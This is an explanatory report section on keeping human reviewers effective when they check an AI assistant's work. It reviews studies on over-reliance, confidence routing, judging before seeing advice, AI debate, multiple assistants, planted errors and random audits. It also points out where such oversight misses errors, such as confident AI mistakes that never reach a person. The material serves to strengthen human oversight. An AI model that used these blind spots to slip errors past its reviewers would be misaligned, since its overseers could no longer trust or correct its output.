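A good way of working lets the reviewer keep catching errors that the assistant misses, without taking more time than a busy team will accept. The possible gain depends on how many of those errors she could find alone. In the running example, she catches 4 of the assistant's 20 misses when she works alone and 2 when she sees its output, so even a perfect safeguard would only reduce the number of errors that both miss from 18 to 16. A safeguard could have helped Skitka's student pilots far more, because they caught nearly everything without the aid.

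### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared many ways of presenting the same AI help. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while crowd workers checking alone were right 75.1% of the time.

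The researchers then compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. (The 45% in the table follows from the published averages.)

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
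| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with selected evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters' accuracy rose 8 points where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose more where it was right but fell about 16 points where it was wrong. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. Raters still relied too much on verdicts when they were paid a bonus for accuracy.

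Every form of help slowed these raters, and search results alone slowed them most. But the law students who checked debt cases for Worledge and colleagues worked faster with an assistant that quoted the files, because they didn't have to search for each fact. The fact-checking raters may have spent extra time opening linked pages. The effort of checking also affects reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task.

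The evidence-only result is a limited guide to errors the assistant misses, because Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right. In some of the "wrong" cases, the AI may have found the decisive page and misread it, and a rater who saw the page could do better. If the search never found that page, the evidence would not help the rater.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences without help, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, cut accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tests its assistant on new reviewers therefore needs to test it again once they have experience.

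In code review, an evidence-only assistant might show test results and every function that calls the changed code, without saying what is wrong. This idea extrapolates from fact-checking. It would help a reviewer catch the double charge only if one of the tests simulated a timeout.

### Sending people only the doubtful items

Jain and colleagues chose the 280 sentences because people were better than the AI on them. A majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Confidence routing, which uses the AI's verdict where the AI is confident and the human vote elsewhere, raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people also had search results and evidence.

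This is complementarity, and it takes little human time because people check only 15% of the sentences. But the last two points may come partly from practice, since the researchers let people from earlier rounds take part. In the later round with practised raters, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

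The main weakness for shared blind spots is that people never see the errors the AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 doubtful sentences that the raters checked. The other 125 went unchecked, so accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5% even if the raters had made no mistakes.

These 125 errors are also the ones most likely to come from a blind spot. The AI's confidence was based on how often its repeated runs gave the same answer, so a mistake it made in every run received full confidence. If the online shop's assistant always treats a timed-out payment as failed, it will approve the double charge in all 50 runs, so the engineer will never see the code.

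Asking people to also decide the sentences the AI was confident about would lower accuracy. On those 1,638 sentences, the published figures imply that the human majority vote was right about 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the AI.

Other measures of confidence have the same problem. Shi and colleagues, whose routing rules added nothing on average, asked models to state their confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet reported higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini about 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Routing also failed to undo the harm from assistance. On items Sonnet got wrong, routing to raters who had seen its candidate answers was 7.2 points less accurate than routing to unassisted raters.

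### Judging before seeing the advice

If the engineer writes down her own findings before the assistant's comments appear, the comments can't change what she has already found. Researchers class this as "cognitive forcing", a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the most important ingredient. Participants could still see that ingredient in the photograph, just as an engineer can read a line the review assistant hasn't commented on.

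| Condition | Found the right ingredient when the AI had missed it | Found it overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| AI suggestion with a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the catches that people lost with the ordinary design, without lowering overall accuracy. The three forcing steps were judging first, waiting 30 seconds, and clicking a button to see the suggestion, and there was no significant difference between them. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down somehow more strongly than it supports judging first in particular.

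When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A company that chooses its review tool by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, but this difference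 could also be chance.

But that trial had little power to show the benefit of independence. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following it was usually wise, and the researchers did not report separate scores for the cases the AI got wrong. Doctors who judged first also pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and its supposedly independent opinion then seemed to follow theirs, so an assistant should finish its review before it receives the reviewer's notes.

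Once people have committed to an answer, they tend to keep it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with them, people kept a correct first answer 80% of the time, but switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time.

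Berger and colleagues therefore propose never showing people the AI's advice. A person and an AI each judge the case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Where the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. With two possible answers, the procedure corrects an AI error only if both people get it right. If each person would correct 60% of the AI's errors, independently of the other, the pair would correct only 36%.

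A team looking for bugs does not need this vote, because an engineer who suspects a double charge can prove it with a test. The team can combine her list with the assistant's. In the running example, this would restore her 4 catches and leave 16 bugs uncaught, provided she does a full review first. The mammogram experiments suggest she might not. Requiring written findings would discourage a cursory first review, but it would also take time.

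### Two AI advocates

Another approach is to have one AI argue that the work is sound and another argue that it is flawed. Because the two disagree, the reviewer can't simply defer to AI.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared such debates with a single AI consultant. Human judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 decided whether claims about it were true, and they were more accurate after a debate. However, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so it was a much worse adviser than most review assistants. When it argued against what mainstream judges already believed, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

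Jain and colleagues also tested a debate condition, in which raters saw two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they also gained nothing where it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unassisted raters. They had twice as much text to read as raters in the next-longest condition and may have ignored it. The model had also not been trained to argue both sides.

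In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the gains from training a critic came from a debate judged by an AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people may respond differently. Either way, a debate can only help with errors that one of the advocates raises. If both advocates run on a model that overlooks the retry, the engineer will read two long arguments that don't mention it.

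### A different assistant, or several

People judged real items in all the experiments above. Support for the remaining methods comes from tests without reviewers, simulations, or reasoning from related evidence.

Using an assistant from a different developer than the overseen model can remove some shared errors, though leading models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. Using several assistants can help more. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools on the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven missed errors were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

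A second assistant does nothing to preserve the reviewer's independence, but it may stop more errors than independence would. If it catches 10 of the 20 errors the first assistant misses, at most 10 get through, even if the engineer finds none herself. With only the first assistant, 16 get through if she catches every error she would have caught unassisted. This is a strong argument for buying a second assistant before redesigning how people work, at least where reviewers working alone catch few of the errors the first assistant misses.

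Using several assistants takes reviewers an unknown amount of extra time, because each assistant adds its own false alarms and Litvak did not measure them. Reviewers may also find it harder to disagree with several AIs than with one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) investigates this pressure to conform.

### Giving people what the assistant does not cover

If assistants are weak on omissions, the engineer could concentrate on those. Before opening the code, she could list what the change must do, such as checking who may issue refunds, then look for each item. One developer in the study by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues suggested a similar order. He would read an AI summary, look for problems himself, and only then ask the AI whether there were any more. Nobody measured whether this catches more bugs. Shi and colleagues tried to hand people the parts a model was unsure of, but this mostly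 failed because the model rarely left anything for them to do.

Reviewers can also check whole cases that the AI did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if wrong payments reach 6% of the total. The simulation used real records of payment errors and covered 27 jurisdictions at or above that limit. A hypothetical AI flagged 80% of the errors that would be visible in a case file, but missed all those that left no trace there, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

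When staff checked only the AI's flags, 19 of the 27 jurisdictions got below 6%. When staff then checked unflagged cases too, without searching flagged cases for further errors, 26 did. All 27 did when staff also checked the unflagged parts of flagged cases, but usually at a higher cost.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that people correct errors at fixed rates. Checking a flag took 5 minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case took 10 minutes and had a 50% chance of correcting any error there. With four in five flags real, staff checking flags would correct an error about every 8 minutes. If one in 20 unflagged parts contained an error, ordinary checks of those parts would take 400 minutes per correction. This would rise to 800 minutes if staff looked less carefully because the AI had passed the case, and corrected only 25% of errors.

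Chohlas-Wood tested higher success rates for ordinary checks but none below 50%. The simulation therefore shows how valuable checking unflagged cases is if people remain as careful as before, but it can't show whether they would.

### Regular seeded errors with feedback

Planting errors in the engineer's normal work, then telling her which ones she missed, could teach her where relying on the assistant lets errors through. Airports already plant fictional threats in X-ray images, but no one seems to have tested whether feedback on planted errors helps people catch errors that an assistant misses.

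In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught only 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of false positives but 40% of false negatives, where the AI had overlooked something. The study used the planted errors to measure the experts' performance and did not test whether feedback would improve it.

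For training, the shop should plant errors that the assistant missed. If it plants errors of every kind and scores the engineer on all of them, she can get 80% by accepting the assistant's flags, and the feedback will teach her to rely on it. With one planted error in every 50 changes and 20 minutes per review, a shop with 4,000 changes a year would plant 80 errors and spend about 27 extra hours reviewing them, plus the time to write them and keep them from reaching customers.

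### A random share without the assistant

Finally, the shop could have a second engineer review a random 10% of approved changes without seeing the assistant's comments. Suppose the 4,000 changes contain the 100 errors from the running example. The first reviews take 1,333 hours a year, so the second reviews would add 133 hours. The sample would contain an average of 1.8 of the 18 errors that escape the first review.

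If the second engineer finds a fifth of these, the audit will reveal one joint miss about every three years. The rate may be lower, because errors that were too hard for the first engineer may also be too hard for the second. If she can find only the 2 errors that the first engineer would have caught without the assistant's influence, the audit will reveal one every five years.

The shop could give her an hour per change to write new tests, which might let her find half of the errors. It could also send her the code where the assistant is weakest, instead of a random selection. Suppose, in line with the earlier example of timing bugs, that timing-related code makes up a tenth of all changes but contains four-fifths of the joint misses.

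| Changes in the 10% audit | Added hours a year | Joint misses among them | Joint misses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 minutes each | 133 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Random, an hour each with new tests | 400 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| All timing-related code, 20 minutes each | 133 | 14.4 | 2.9 |

Targeting finds far more errors per hour, but the shop has to know where the assistant is weak, and it learns nothing about the other 90% of changes. A small random sample still helps find weaknesses nobody suspects.

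Random audits are more productive where errors are common and items are quick to check. In the fact-checking data, a 10% sample of the AI's confident verdicts would contain 164 sentences and about 12 of the 125 hidden errors. At the raters' pace in the first round, collecting five or six ratings per sentence would take about 36 hours. If the majority vote caught half of these errors, the audit would find about six. The raters would also dispute about 23 correct verdicts, so an expert would have to settle 29 disagreements.

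An auditor can do better still with information that the first reviewer and the assistant never had. Each month, American states draw a random sample of households receiving SNAP benefits. Chohlas-Wood describes how auditors interview the recipients again and gather new information about their circumstances, so they can find income that doesn't appear in the file. The shop could similarly compare a sample of orders with the payment company's records, where the double charge would show up as two payments for one order.
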